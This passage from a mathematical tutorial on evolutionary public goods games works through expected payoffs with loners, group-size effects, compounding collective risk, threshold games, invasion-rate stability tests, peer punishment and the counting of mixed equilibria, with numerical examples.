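In the worked state, f is 0.4 and the mean of 1/S is 0.3875, so P_D = 0.0625 + 3 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.3875) = 0.7975, which matches the full sum.

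For cooperators, it is easier to work with the gain from switching. A cooperator in a group of S who switched to defecting would save 1 and lose r/S, for a gain of 1 − r/S. (The 2004 paper describes this switch in the wrong direction just before its formula, but the formula is correct.) A lone participant gains nothing by switching, because both types then earn σ. If we average 1 − r/S over all group sizes and then remove the term for S = 1, which is (1 − r)z^(N−1), we get the defectors' advantage over cooperators:

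F(z) = P_D − P_C = 1 + (r − 1)z^(N−1) − (r/N)(1 − z^N)/(1 − z)

In the worked example, F(0.5) = 1 + 0.125 − 1.1625 = −0.0375, so P_C = 0.7975 + 0.0375 = 0.835. If the contribution is c instead of 1, F and the second term of P_D are both multiplied by c.

The advantage depends on the share of loners, z, but not on the loner's payoff, σ, or on the mix of cooperators and defectors. σ cancels because lone cooperators and lone defectors both receive it, and the mix cancels because the partners' contributions are worth the same to either type. With N = 5 and r = 3, F falls from 0.4 when there are no loners to 0.21 at z = 0.25, −0.04 at z = 0.5 and −0.20 at z = 0.75. It then returns towards zero as z approaches 1, since almost every participant is alone.

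The population average has a simple formula too. In any group of at least two, each cooperator adds r − 1 to the group's total payoff, however the members share the pool. Compared with a population in which everyone earns σ, the active groups gain r − 1 for each cooperator and give up σ for each participant. A participant has at least one partner with probability 1 − z^(N−1), so

P_avg = σ + [(r − 1)x − σ(1 − z)] × (1 − z^(N−1))

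For the worked state, this formula gives 1 + (0.4 − 0.5) × 0.9375 = 0.90625. It doesn't use P_C or P_D, so it is a useful check on them.

Group sizes can also vary for reasons unrelated to loners. The expected payoff must then be averaged over players rather than groups, because larger groups contain more players. *Consequences of fluctuating group size for the evolution of cooperation* (2010) gives the probability that a player is in a group of size S as Sq_S divided by the average group size, where q_S is the fraction of groups with S members. For example, if half the groups have two members and half have eight, 80% of players are in groups of eight. With r = 3 and c = 1, a player who switches to defection loses 0.5 in a group of two and gains 0.625 in a group of eight, so the average gain is 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.4. Weighting the two group sizes equally would incorrectly give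 0.0625.

### How cooperators can earn more when defectors win in every group

In another case of Simpson's paradox, cooperators earn 0.0375 more than defectors on average in the worked example, even though a defector earns 1 more than a cooperator in every mixed group.

*Cooperation in microbial communities and their biotechnological applications* recounts a well-known case from graduate admissions at Berkeley in the early 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, which looked like discrimination against women, but the figures for individual departments showed no such bias. The overall gap arose because more women had applied to the departments that were hardest to get into.

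Hauert and colleagues illustrate the paradox with two groups of ten players, with r = 5 and a contribution of $1:

| | Cooperators | Defectors | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8 | 2 | $3 | $4 |
| Group B | 2 | 8 | $0 | $1 |
| Average across both groups | | | $2.40 | $1.60 |

Defectors earn $1 more than cooperators in each group, but eight of the ten cooperators and only two of the ten defectors are in the group with the larger pool.

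Random grouping need not produce the reversal seen in the example. In a large population with equal numbers of both types and no loners, random groups of ten would give defectors $2.25 on average and cooperators $1.75. Groups as uneven as A and B would sometimes form, but evenly mixed groups would be too common for cooperators to earn more on average.

Loners change this by making some groups small. A cooperator's own contribution is a large part of a small group's pool, so cooperators are in better-funded groups on average, even when partners come together at random. The effect outweighs the cost of contributing if r is greater than S. We can see this by splitting the worked state by group size:

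| Group size S | Probability | Defector expects | Cooperator expects | Contribution to cooperators' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.10 | +0.125 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.65 | −0.0625 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.96 | 0.56 | −0.025 |

Cooperators do better than defectors only in pairs, where they lead by 0.5, as in the earlier example. This gain is slightly larger than their losses in groups of four and five. If r were below 2, cooperators would lose even in pairs, and no share of loners could put them ahead of defectors.

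According to *Evolution-proof inhibitors of public good cooperation*, experimenters found the same reversal in groups of *E. coli* that they had assembled from few founding cells, a method that tends to make groups uneven. Another team found no evidence of it in naturally growing microcolonies of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The paradox therefore helps cooperators only if groups differ enough, and a modeller has to calculate whether they do.

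### Risks that compound with each defector

Some payoffs depend on the co-players through a product. In *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) study groups that may suffer a collective failure, in which every member loses the same amount. Each defector multiplies the group's chance of avoiding failure by ρ, a number between 0 and 1, so a focal contributor with j defecting co-players avoids failure with probability ρ^j.

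To average this, treat each co-player as a separate factor. The factor is ρ with probability y and 1 otherwise, so its mean is 1 − (1 − ρ)y. The draws are independent, which means that the mean of the product is the product of the means:

E[ρ^j] = (1 − (1 − ρ)y)^(N−1)

Here E is the average over random groups. For a focal defector, the result has another factor of ρ, because the focal player also adds to the risk.

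Suppose ρ = 0.5, and 30% of the population defects in the compulsory game with N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1. A contributor avoids failure with probability 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.522 and a defector with probability 0.261. If failure lowers a player's payoff by 1.7, contributing reduces the expected loss from failure by 1.7 × (0.522 − 0.261) ≈ 0.444. Defecting saves only 0.4, so contributors do better.

Substituting the average number of defectors for j in ρ^j would give the opposite answer. The four co-players include 1.2 defectors on average, and 0.5^1.2 is 0.435. Contributing would then seem to reduce the expected loss by 0.370, and defectors would appear to have the higher expected payoff. This method underestimates the chance of avoiding failure because groups with few defectors raise the mean of ρ^j more than groups with many defectors lower it.

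Setting ρ to zero gives the probability (1 − y)^(N−1) that none of the co-players defects. The same reasoning applies to any type. *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence* (2025) uses the complement, 1 − (1 − z)^(N−1), for the probability that a reciprocator (a player who helps in return for help) has at least one other reciprocator in the group. If 30% of the population are reciprocators and N = 5, this probability is 76%, even though the average number of reciprocators among the co-players is 1.2.

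### Thresholds and the player who completes them

Some public goods exist only if enough people contribute. Suppose everyone in the group receives a benefit b if at least T members contribute, and contributors pay c whether or not the group reaches the threshold. Switching to cooperation changes the outcome only if exactly T − 1 co-players contribute. If fewer do, the group still fails, and if more do, it succeeds anyway. As Peña and colleagues show, the whole benefit of switching is in that one case. The expected gain is

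b × [(N − 1)!/((T − 1)!(N − T)!)] x^(T−1) (1 − x)^(N−T) − c

where x is the share of contributors. *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (2026) calls groups in which one player's choice makes this difference pivotal.

For N = 5, T = 3, b = 3, c = 1 and x = 0.4, the probability that exactly two of the four co-players contribute is 6 × 0.4² × 0.6² = 0.3456, so the expected gain from contributing is 3 × 0.3456 − 1 ≈ 0.037. Computing the two payoffs separately gives the same difference. A cooperator's group reaches the threshold if at least two co-players contribute, which has probability 0.5248, so the cooperator's expected payoff is 3 × 0.5248 − 1 ≈ 0.574. A defector's group needs at least three contributing co-players, which has probability 0.1792, so the defector's expected payoff is 3 × 0.1792 ≈ 0.538.

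With more than two strategies, we can often combine those that have the same effect. If the threshold depends only on how many people contribute, we only need to count the co-players who contribute. For a group of five with three strategies, this reduces the number of cases from fifteen to five. In the game of Li and colleagues, a quorum of specialised cooperators activates protection against failure. In this game, the modeller also has to weight each pivotal group by its risk of failure, since protection is worth little in a group with few defectors.

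### Common errors

A frequent mistake is to draw N co-players instead of N − 1, even though the focal player already fills one of the N places in the group. For the population state in the worked example, where N = 5, drawing five co-players gives the payoffs of a game with N = 6. Defectors then appear to earn 0.078 more than cooperators, when in the correct game they earn 0.0375 less.

A related mistake in the two-strategy game is to give both types the same share of the pool, rcx. This leaves out the effect of the focal player's own contribution. In the worked example, defectors then appear to earn 1 more than cooperators instead of 0.4.

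Inserting average numbers into a nonlinear payoff can also reverse a result, as it did with the compounding risk. In the worked state of the loner game, a participant's group has three members on average. Since r is also 3, using this average would make cooperators and defectors appear to earn the same. At z = 0.48, the average size is 3.08, and 1 − 3/3.08 puts defectors ahead by 0.026, whereas the correct formula puts cooperators ahead by 0.018.

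Average group size can still give a rough estimate. *Coupled dynamics of mobility and pattern formation in optional public goods games* (2012) inserts it into the loner formula to approximate the multiplication factor at which loners die out. Using the average is too crude when the payoffs are close, as they are near any mixed equilibrium. For nonlinear games, the full sum is the safe default.

In a threshold game, the focal player counts towards the threshold, which is easy to forget. A focal contributor therefore needs T − 1 contributing co-players, while a focal defector needs T. If a program requires T in both cases, the benefit cancels when the two payoffs are compared. In the example above, contributing would seem to lose the full cost of 1, although it actually gains 0.037.

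Finally, some descriptions of a game with optional participation don't specify what a lone participant earns. Traulsen and Hauert require at least two participants because a single one can't sustain a public good, but other rules are possible. If a lone cooperator could invest alone, the payoff would be r − 1 = 2, and a lone defector would get nothing. If accepting the invitation meant giving up the loner's payoff, both would get nothing. The worked state has four loners as co-players only one time in sixteen, but the rule still has a visible effect:

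| What a lone participant earns | P_C | P_D | Lone cooperator's payoff minus loner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loner's payoff, σ = 1 | 0.835 | 0.7975 | 0 |
| 2 as a cooperator, 0 as a defector | 0.8975 | 0.735 | +1 |
| Nothing | 0.7725 | 0.735 | −1 |

The last column matters most when almost everyone is a loner, because nearly all participants are then alone. A rare cooperator would spread if investing alone yielded 2, and die out if a lone participant earned nothing. *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (2024) finds a similar effect in a game without loners, in which people keep joining and leaving groups. If some groups have only one member, there are always conditions under which cooperators take over the population.

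## Testing whether a homogeneous state is stable

A population in which everyone uses the same strategy is always an equilibrium of the replicator equation, but it is stable only if rare newcomers using another strategy cannot spread. Testing this is much easier than computing expected payoffs in general, because the other members of a rare newcomer's group almost always use the original strategy.

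### The invasion-rate test

Suppose almost everyone uses strategy i and a tiny share x_j uses strategy j. With 1% defectors among cooperators in groups of five, for example, a defector's four co-players are all cooperators 96% of the time. As x_j shrinks, the expected payoff of j approaches the payoff of a single j among N − 1 users of i. The population average approaches what users of i earn among themselves. If π_j(i) is a j player's payoff when all N − 1 co-players use i, the replicator equation becomes

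x_j′ ≈ λ_j x_j, where λ_j = π_j(i) − π_i(i)

The number λ_j is the invasion rate of j. With n strategies, each corner of the simplex has n − 1 of these rates. Two rare strategies affect each other only when their users are in the same group, which adds terms proportional to the product of two small shares. Those terms vanish faster than x_j, so each invasion rate is an eigenvalue of the dynamics at the corner, and we don't have to compute the eigenvalues from a matrix.

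- If all the rates are negative, the homogeneous state is asymptotically stable.
- If at least one rate is positive, it is unstable.
- If no rate is positive but some are zero, the rates don't settle the question.

The test covers only small disturbances. Several homogeneous states of the same game can pass it, and a large enough group of newcomers may still take over a population in a state that passes.

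A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no single player can gain by switching strategy. It is strict if every switch would make the player worse off. A homogeneous state with only negative rates is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium, and one with no positive rates is a Nash equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund state that, under the replicator equation, every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable and every stable equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, but neither statement holds in reverse. Bukowski and Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*, state for groups of any size that stable equilibria are Nash equilibria. *Evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) extends the linear test to games in which players have different roles. Strict equilibria again pass the test, while the others require further analysis.

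### The three corners of the loner game

In the worked example (N = 5, r = 3, c = 1, σ = 1), the test uses only three of the fifteen possible sets of co-players: four cooperators, four defectors and four loners.

| Everyone is a | Everyone earns | Rate for cooperators | Rate for defectors | Rate for loners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 2 | – | +0.4 | −1 |
| Defector | 0 | −0.4 | – | +1 |
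| Loner | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A lone defector among cooperators earns 2.4, which is 0.4 more than the residents, while a loner earns 1 instead of 2. The rates among defectors are the two eigenvalues found earlier. In general, the rates are c(1 − r/N) and σ − (r − 1)c among cooperators, and −c(1 − r/N) and σ among defectors. For any r between 1 and N and any σ between 0 and (r − 1)c, each corner has one positive and one negative rate, so both are saddles.

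The rates among loners are zero because a lone participant gets the loner's payoff, so they don't depend on r or σ. Either of the alternative rules considered earlier would change them to +1 or −1 and make the test conclusive.

### What to do with a zero

A zero rate means a newcomer does exactly as well as the residents when it is the only newcomer in its group. We then check how newcomers do when a group contains two of them.

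Take a population of loners with a small share ε of cooperators and no defectors. A cooperator has at least one partner with a probability of about 4ε. Cooperators who play together earn 2 each, or 1 more than loners, so cooperators are ahead by about 4ε on average. Their share grows as

ε′ ≈ 4ε²

Under this equation, 1/ε falls by 4 per unit of time. For the cooperators' share to rise from 1% to 10%, 1/ε must fall from 100 to 10, which takes 90/4 = 22.5 units. The full equation, ε′ = ε(1 − ε)[1 − (1 − ε)⁴], gives 24. Loners among defectors have a positive invasion rate and make the same rise in 2.4 units. The difference is larger at smaller shares; for example, cooperators take about 225 units to rise from 0.1% to 1%.

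Defectors among loners, by contrast, die out slowly. When two of them meet, each earns 0 instead of 1, so on the edge without cooperators ε′ ≈ −4ε². Their share takes 22.5 time units to fall from 10% to 1%.

Each homogeneous state is unstable because one other strategy can invade it: defectors invade cooperators, loners invade defectors, and cooperators invade loners. These results describe only the corners and edges of the triangle, so they do not determine whether a mixed population cycles.

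When a rare strategy's growth rate starts at zero, how fast it spreads depends heavily on the imitation rule. With α = 1/2.8, cooperators among loners rise from 1% to 10% in about 67 revisions per person under proportional imitation. If people know expected payoffs and copy whoever has the higher one, the same rise takes 2.4 revisions per person, because they copy as readily for a tiny advantage as for a large one.

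### A shortcut for two strategies

For any two strategies, a result of Peña and colleagues replaces the expansion in ε. Let d_k be the gain from using the newcomers' strategy instead of the residents' when k of the co-players are newcomers. The homogeneous state is stable if the first non-zero number in the list d_0, d_1, …, d_(N−1) is negative, and unstable if it is positive. If that number is d_k, a small share x of newcomers changes as

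x′ ≈ [(N − 1)!/(k!(N − 1 − k)!)] d_k x^(k+1)

For cooperators among loners, the list is 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. The first non-zero number is d_1 = 1, and the formula gives 4x², as before.

In a threshold game with refunds, the number that decides stability can be well down the list. Suppose each member of a group of five gets a benefit of 3 if at least three contribute, and contributors pay 1 but get it back if the group falls short. In a group of defectors, the first and second contributors neither gain nor lose. A third secures the benefit and gains 2, and any further contributor loses 1. The list is 0, 0, 2, −1, −1, and its first nonzero number is positive, so contributors can invade. While their share x is small, it grows at a rate of about 12x³, so a rise from 1% to 10% takes about 410 units of time. Without the refund, the first number would be −1 and the population of defectors would be stable.

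### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Maynard Smith and Price's definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy handles ties in a similar way. In a group game, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if its users earn more than users of any alternative when that alternative is rare enough. Broom, Cannings and Vickers (1997), in *Multi-Player Matrix Games*, turn this definition into a step-by-step comparison. The first step compares the resident's payoff with the newcomer's when all N − 1 co-players are residents. If the payoffs tie, the next step compares them with one newcomer among the co-players, then with two, and so on. The resident must earn more at the first step where the payoffs differ. A strict Nash equilibrium passes at the first step.

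Broom (2003), in *The use of multiplayer game theory in the modelling of biological populations*, treats cases that need the later steps as exceptional for homogeneous states. That is reasonable if the payoffs are arbitrary numbers, because these would rarely be exactly equal. In public goods games, however, the rules often create ties. For example, a lone participant has no game to play and so earns the same as a non-participant, and a punisher among cooperators earns the same as they do because there is nobody to punish.

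According to Bukowski and Miękisz, evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability for groups of any size, and with two strategies they are equivalent. With three or more strategies, a state can be asymptotically stable without being evolutionarily stable. Calculating eigenvalues can therefore identify stable states that a test for evolutionary stability would miss.

When several newcomer strategies earn the same as residents against residents, checking them one at a time is not enough. Suppose that residents always earn 0 in a two-person game, and that newcomers of types A and B also earn 0 against residents. Two A players who meet lose 1 each, as do two B players, but an A and a B who meet gain 5 each. Either type dies out if it is introduced alone, but an equal mixture invades because its members gain 2 on average when they meet each other. The definition of evolutionary stability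 covers this case because it also requires residents to resist players who randomise between A and B.

The loner game also shows why asymptotic stability requires a state to be both attracting and stable. Hauert and colleagues prove that with r = 1.8 and σ = 0.5, every population that starts with all three types present eventually returns to the all-loner state. That state is attracting, but it isn't stable, because if the few participants among the loners are nearly all cooperators, they multiply until they make up most of the population. Defectors then overtake them, and loners replace the defectors. A modeller who checked only where the population ends up would miss this temporary rise in cooperation.

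### Peer punishment: four strategies and their payoffs

In the compulsory game with fines from Hauert and colleagues' 2004 paper, a zero rate remains zero however far one expands. The game's four strategies are:

- punishing cooperators, who contribute and fine defectors;
- mild cooperators, who contribute but don't fine anyone;
- plain defectors, who do neither;
- punishing defectors, who don't contribute but fine others who don't.

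The parameters are again N = 5, r = 1.5 and c = 4. Each fine is β = 2 and costs the punisher γ = 1. Let x be the share of all contributors and v the share of all punishers, whether or not they contribute. Each player expects to receive 4.8x from the others' contributions. Contributing costs 2.8 after subtracting the contributor's own return. A defector expects to pay 8v in fines, and a punisher expects to spend 4(1 − x) on fining.

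| Strategy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Punishing cooperator | 4.8x − 2.8 − 4(1 − x) |
| Mild cooperator | 4.8x − 2.8 |
| Plain defector | 4.8x − 8v |
| Punishing defector | 4.8x − 8v − 4(1 − x) |

Setting x and v to 0 or 1 gives the invasion rates at all four corners:

| Everyone is a | Everyone earns | Punishing cooperators | Mild cooperators | Plain defectors | Punishing defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
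| Punishing cooperator | 2 | – | 0 | −5.2 | −5.2 |
| Mild cooperator | 2 | 0 | – | +2.8 | +2.8 |
| Plain defector | 0 | −6.8 | −2.8 | – | −4 |
| Punishing defector | −12 | +5.2 | +9.2 | +4 | – |

Only the population of plain defectors passes the test outright. A population of punishing cooperators can keep out both kinds of defector but not mild cooperators, because punishing and mild cooperators behave identically when there is nobody to fine.

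### The conserved ratio

Contributing and punishing affect a player's payoff separately. Fining costs 4(1 − x) whether or not the punisher contributes, so the payoffs of a punishing cooperator and a plain defector add up to the same total as those of a mild cooperator and a punishing defector. Under the replicator equation, differences in payoff determine how ratios of shares change. It follows that the ratio

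(punishing cooperators × plain defectors)/(mild cooperators × punishing defectors)

never changes while all four types are present. The space of population states is a solid tetrahedron, and each path stays on a single curved surface inside it. Instead of a three-dimensional problem, we have a family of two-dimensional ones.

The simplest surface is the one where the ratio is 1, which means that punishers are equally common among contributors and defectors. There the shares x and v obey

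x′ = x(1 − x)(8v − 2.8)

v′ = −4v(1 − v)(1 − x)

Contributors increase only while more than 35% of the population punishes, and punishers decline as long as any defectors remain. The outcome depends on whether the defectors die out before punishment becomes too rare. If half the population contributes at the start and 75% punishes, the defectors disappear, and the population ends with everyone contributing and 41% punishing. If only 70% punishes at the start, the population ends with no one contributing or punishing.

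### A line of equilibria

Without defectors, punishing and mild cooperators earn the same in every group, so any mixture of the two is an equilibrium. These mixtures form a line between two corners of the tetrahedron. Every gain from switching between the two strategies is zero, so higher-order terms cannot make one strategy earn more than the other.

The invasion-rate test still works for the missing strategies. If a fraction v of the cooperators punish, a rare defector saves 2.8 by not contributing and expects 8v in fines. Both kinds of defector therefore have an invasion rate of 2.8 − 8v, which is negative only if v is above 35%. The general threshold is

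v = c(N − r)/[βN(N − 1)]

Above the threshold, each mixture is stable but not asymptotically stable. If a few defectors appear, they die out, but the population ends up at a slightly different point on the line. Below the threshold, defectors spread.

With N = 10, the threshold drops to about 19%. Defecting now saves 3.4 instead of 2.8, but nine co-players, instead of four, might fine a defector. This result assumes that every punisher fines every defector at full cost. If punishers shared the work or assumed that somebody else would do it, larger groups would have less of an advantage.

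### Why drift leads to defection

In any finite population, the mix of punishing and mild cooperators changes by chance, a process known as drift. Payoffs do not counteract these changes, so the share of punishers can rise or fall, and it eventually drops below 35%.

Occasional defectors speed up the decline. While they are present, punishers pay to fine them and mild cooperators don't, so the share of punishers falls until the defectors are gone. If 1% plain defectors enter a population of cooperators of whom 60% punish, that share falls by about half a percentage point. If 90% punish, it falls by less than a tenth of a point, because the defectors die out sooner and there are few mild cooperators to copy. Even without drift, about 175 such influxes, each followed by a recovery, would bring the punishers from 90% to the threshold, and about 25 would bring them there from 60%.

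Once plain defectors have taken over, small disturbances can't bring cooperation back, because the other three strategies all have negative invasion rates. Loners could invade if players were free to stay out. Hauert and colleagues conclude that random shocks always establish defection in the long run. In the online tutorial *Reward & Punishment*, Hauert (2005) adds that larger groups may stay cooperative for longer, because their threshold is lower and they must drift further to reach it.

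Even this temporary cooperation depends on the imitation rule. In calculations without punishing defectors, Hauert and colleagues find that populations using copy-if-better or best reply go directly to defection. Under the replicator equation, mild cooperators gain very slowly when defectors are rare, because fining then costs punishers very little. Under copy-if-better, mild cooperators gain at full speed whenever they earn even slightly more than punishers. If the population starts with 1% defectors and 90% of the cooperators punish, punishers fall to 35% after about three revisions per person. Defectors have fallen to about 0.06% by then, but they grow to half the population over about the next seven revisions per person.

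### A small reputation effect

The cooperative state is vulnerable because punishing and mild cooperators earn the same payoff there. Hauert and colleagues break this tie by letting players occasionally learn about their co-players. If nobody else in the group punishes, a contributor learns this and withholds the contribution with a small probability μ.

This makes it costly to be known as someone who doesn't punish. In a group with a punisher, none of the punisher's co-players can safely withhold. A mild cooperator has no such protection. With N = 5, the payoff of a punishing cooperator minus that of a mild one is now

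4.8μx(1 − v)³ − 4(1 − x)

The first term is the value of the contributions that a mild cooperator loses, and the second is the cost of fining defectors. With μ = 0.2 and no defectors, punishers earn 0.12 more than mild cooperators when half the cooperators are mild. They still earn more as long as defectors make up less than about 3% of the population.

The points on the line are no longer equilibria, and the population moves along the line toward more punishment. Punishing cooperators can now invade a population of mild cooperators, at a rate of +0.96. In a population of plain defectors, the invasion rates are all still negative: −2.24 for mild cooperators, −6.24 for punishing cooperators and −4 for punishing defectors.

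At the punishing corner, defectors still have a rate of −5.2, and the rate for mild cooperators is still zero. Hauert and colleagues say that linearisation shows this corner to be stable, which is true for pairs but not for larger groups. With N = 5, a mild cooperator loses contributions only if at least three of the four co-players are also mild. Among punishers, a small share s of mild cooperators therefore shrinks as

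s′ ≈ −0.96s⁴

The sign is negative, so the corner is asymptotically stable even though it is not a strict Nash equilibrium. But the population returns to it extremely slowly. Mild cooperators take about 400 units of time to fall from 50% to 10%, and about 350,000 to fall from 10% to 1%, so in practice a population would keep a minority of them. This does little harm, because defectors cannot invade when about a third of the population punishes.

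Only the homogeneous states of punishing cooperators and plain defectors are now stable. Each surface also contains one saddle, and the paths that lead to it separate the starting points that end in cooperation from those that end in defection. With μ = 0.2, the saddle lies where 34% of the population punishes and 6.6% doesn't contribute. As μ approaches zero, the saddle moves to the old threshold at 35% punishers and no defectors. In the 2004 paper's simulations, a substantial range of starting points could lead to cooperation even when μ was very small.

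The opposite kind of information, where defectors sometimes learn that a co-player punishes and contribute to avoid the fine, would do less to sustain punishment. Punishers would benefit only while there were defectors to persuade. Among cooperators alone, punishing and mild players would still earn equal payoffs, so drift would still reduce the share of punishers. Hauert and colleagues note the irony that cooperation becomes stable because cooperators are ready to defect when they expect no punishment.

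Both states can now attract the population under all three imitation rules, but the range of starting points that leads to cooperation varies considerably. It is largest under the replicator equation and smallest under best reply.

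## Finding mixed equilibria and the thresholds at which they appear

A population can also come to rest at a mixture of strategies that all earn the same payoff. Unlike homogeneous states, these mixed equilibria exist only in some games, and many appear only when a parameter such as r passes a threshold. We therefore have to find them before we can test their stability.

### The procedure

With three strategies, the search has three steps:

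1. On each side of the triangle, set the payoffs of the two strategies present equal and solve for their shares.
2. Inside the triangle, set all three payoffs equal and solve the two resulting equations together.
3. At each solution, compute the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that shows how the rates of change respond to small changes in the shares.

For a mixed equilibrium on a side of the triangle, we can write down both eigenvalues. Suppose strategies 1 and 2 have shares u and 1 − u, and let G(u) be P_1 − P_2. One eigenvalue is u(1 − u)G′(u), which is negative if P_1 − P_2 falls as strategy 1 becomes more common. The other is the invasion rate of the absent strategy, P_3 − P_avg. The mixture is asymptotically stable if both are negative. Strategy 3 can therefore invade some mixtures that are stable when only strategies 1 and 2 are present.

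Inside the triangle, let A be P_C − P_D and let B be the third strategy's payoff minus P_D, both as functions of x and z. Subscripts stand for derivatives, so A_x is the rate at which A changes with x. Li and colleagues show that

determinant = xyz(A_x B_z − A_z B_x)

trace = x[(1 − x)A_x − zB_x] + z[(1 − z)B_z − xA_z]

The determinant is the product of the two eigenvalues and the trace is their sum. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if the determinant is positive and the trace is negative. It is a saddle if the determinant is negative.

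In the worked example with loners, there are no mixtures on the sides of the triangle, because one of the two strategies present always earns more than the other. At a mixture inside the triangle, all three payoffs must equal the loner's payoff of 1. By the formula for P_avg, half of the participants must then cooperate, and F(z) = 0 gives z = 0.461. The only mixture therefore has 46% loners and 27% each of cooperators and defectors. It exists only if r is above 2, and its share of loners is 91% at r = 2.1 and 20% at r = 4. The determinant at this mixture is positive but the trace is exactly zero, so the eigenvalues do not determine whether it is stable.

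### How many mixtures to look for

In a two-player game, expected payoffs are linear in the strategies' population shares. With three strategies, setting the payoffs equal gives two straight lines, which cross at most once unless they coincide. By the same algebra, a two-player game with any number of strategies has at most one isolated interior equilibrium, but its dynamics can still vary widely. According to *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point* (Chen, Yi and Ma, 2026), there are four types of dynamics with two strategies and 49 with three, and nobody has completed the classification for more than three.

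In groups of N, payoffs are polynomials of degree up to N − 1, so the straight lines of equal payoff become curves that can cross many times. Gokhale and Traulsen prove that a game with n strategies can have up to (N − 1)^(n−1) isolated interior equilibria. With four players and three strategies, the limit is 9, and they give an example that reaches it. With five players and three strategies, the limit is 16, but the loner game has only one interior equilibrium.

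With two strategies, the gains from switching give a tighter limit on the number of mixtures. Duong, Tran and Han (2018), in *On the distribution of the number of internal equilibria*, use Descartes' rule of signs to find it. They list the gain from using strategy 1 instead of strategy 2 when 0, 1, 2 and so on of the co-players use strategy 1, and count how often the sign changes. The number of mixtures equals this count or is smaller by an even number. In the earlier threshold game, where three of five members must contribute to secure a benefit of 3 each, the gains from contributing are −1, −1, 2, −1 and −1. The sign changes twice, so there are either two mixtures or none.

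Studies of random games give a rough idea of how many equilibria to expect. Researchers draw all the payoffs at random and count the equilibria at which every strategy is present. For three strategies, Duong and Han (2015), in *Analysis of the expected density of internal equilibria*, report these averages:

| Group size | Largest possible number | Average number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.57 |
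| 4 | 9 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 16 | 1.29 |

Their calculation treats the differences between payoffs as independent, which is not quite right when the payoffs themselves are independent. A million simulated games without this assumption gave almost the same averages. But individual games vary widely. In simulations by Gokhale and Traulsen, about 24% of games with four players and three strategies had at least two interior equilibria.

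In two-strategy games with random payoffs, the average number of mixed equilibria grows roughly as √((N − 1)/2) when the group size N is large, according to *Evolutionary dynamics with random payoff matrices* (Duong and Han, 2024). For groups of 101, this is about seven equilibria out of a possible 100, and on average half of them are stable. The average is somewhat lower in games where a player's position in the group matters. In these games, with n strategies, it is exactly (N − 1)^((n−1)/2)/2^(n−1), or 1 for five players and three strategies (Duong and Han, 2023, *Random evolutionary games and random polynomials*).

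Public goods games have far more structure than random games, so these averages can guide how thoroughly to search but don't provide a forecast for any particular game. Duong and Han list random versions of specific group dilemmas, including collective-risk games, among the open problems.

### How a pair of mixtures appears

The threshold game shows how mixtures can appear in pairs. With a benefit b and a contribution of 1, the expected gain from contributing is

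6bx²(1 − x)² − 1

The probability that the focal player is pivotal, 6x²(1 − x)², is highest at x = 0.5, where it equals 0.375. If b is below 1/0.375, or about 2.67, contributing gives a lower payoff than not contributing at every x. At this threshold, the gain from contributing reaches zero only at x = 0.5, and above it there are two mixed equilibria. At b = 3, they have 38% and 62% contributors.

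The mixture with 38% contributors is unstable (eigenvalue +0.48), and the one with 62% is stable (eigenvalue −0.48). A population that starts with more than 38% contributors ends up at 62%, and one that starts with fewer ends up with none. A population of defectors remains stable however large b is, because a single contributor cannot reach the threshold.

A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of equilibria as a parameter passes a threshold. In a saddle-node bifurcation, two equilibria appear together where there were none. At the threshold, they coincide and one eigenvalue is zero.

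### The quorum game

Li and colleagues add a third strategy, the protector, to a compulsory public goods game with a shared risk. Protectors contribute c like ordinary cooperators and pay an extra cost κ to run a protective system, such as disease surveillance. The system works only if the group has at least T protectors, where T is between 2 and N − 1. It then protects everyone in the group, including defectors.

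As before, each defector multiplies the group's chance of avoiding failure by ρ. A group with j defectors therefore fails with probability

p = 1 − ρ^j without a quorum of protectors

p = (1 − ω)(1 − ρ^j) with a quorum

The effectiveness ω lies between 0, for useless protection, and 1, for complete protection. If the group fails, every member loses L. The expected payoffs in a group with j defectors are

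defector: rc(N − j)/N − Lp

cooperator: rc(N − j)/N − c − Lp

protector: rc(N − j)/N − c − κ − Lp

The main parameter values are N = 5, T = 2, r = 2.3, c = 1, κ = 0.4, L = 4 and ρ = 0.247. Without protection, a group with one defector then fails 75% of the time, and one with two defectors fails 94%. At ω = 0.7, a quorum reduces the one-defector failure rate from 75% to 23%.

### When protecting pays

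Cooperators and protectors contribute equally to the pool, so they differ only in the extra cost and in their effect on the quorum. A protector changes the outcome only if exactly T − 1 co-players protect. Averaging over random groups gives

P_protector − P_cooperator = LωΨ − κ

Ψ = [(N − 1)!/((T − 1)!(N − T)!)] z^(T−1) [(1 − z)^(N−T) − (x + ρy)^(N−T)]

Here z is the share of protectors, and Ψ is the probability that the focal player completes the quorum in a group that would otherwise fail. Protecting has a higher payoff than ordinary cooperation if LωΨ > κ.

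The benefit is highest when the share of protectors is intermediate, because a focal protector seldom finds a partner when protectors are rare, and the group usually has a quorum without the focal player when they are common. In a population of defectors and protectors with ω = 0.7, LωΨ is 0.11 when 1% protect, 1.16 when 25% do and 0.01 when 90% do, compared with a cost of 0.4.

The maximum of LωΨ over all population states is 1.66ω. Protectors therefore always earn less than cooperators and die out if ω is below 0.24.

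### The three corners

The corner test gives these invasion rates:

| Everyone is a | Rate for cooperators | Rate for defectors | Rate for protectors |
|---|---|---|---|
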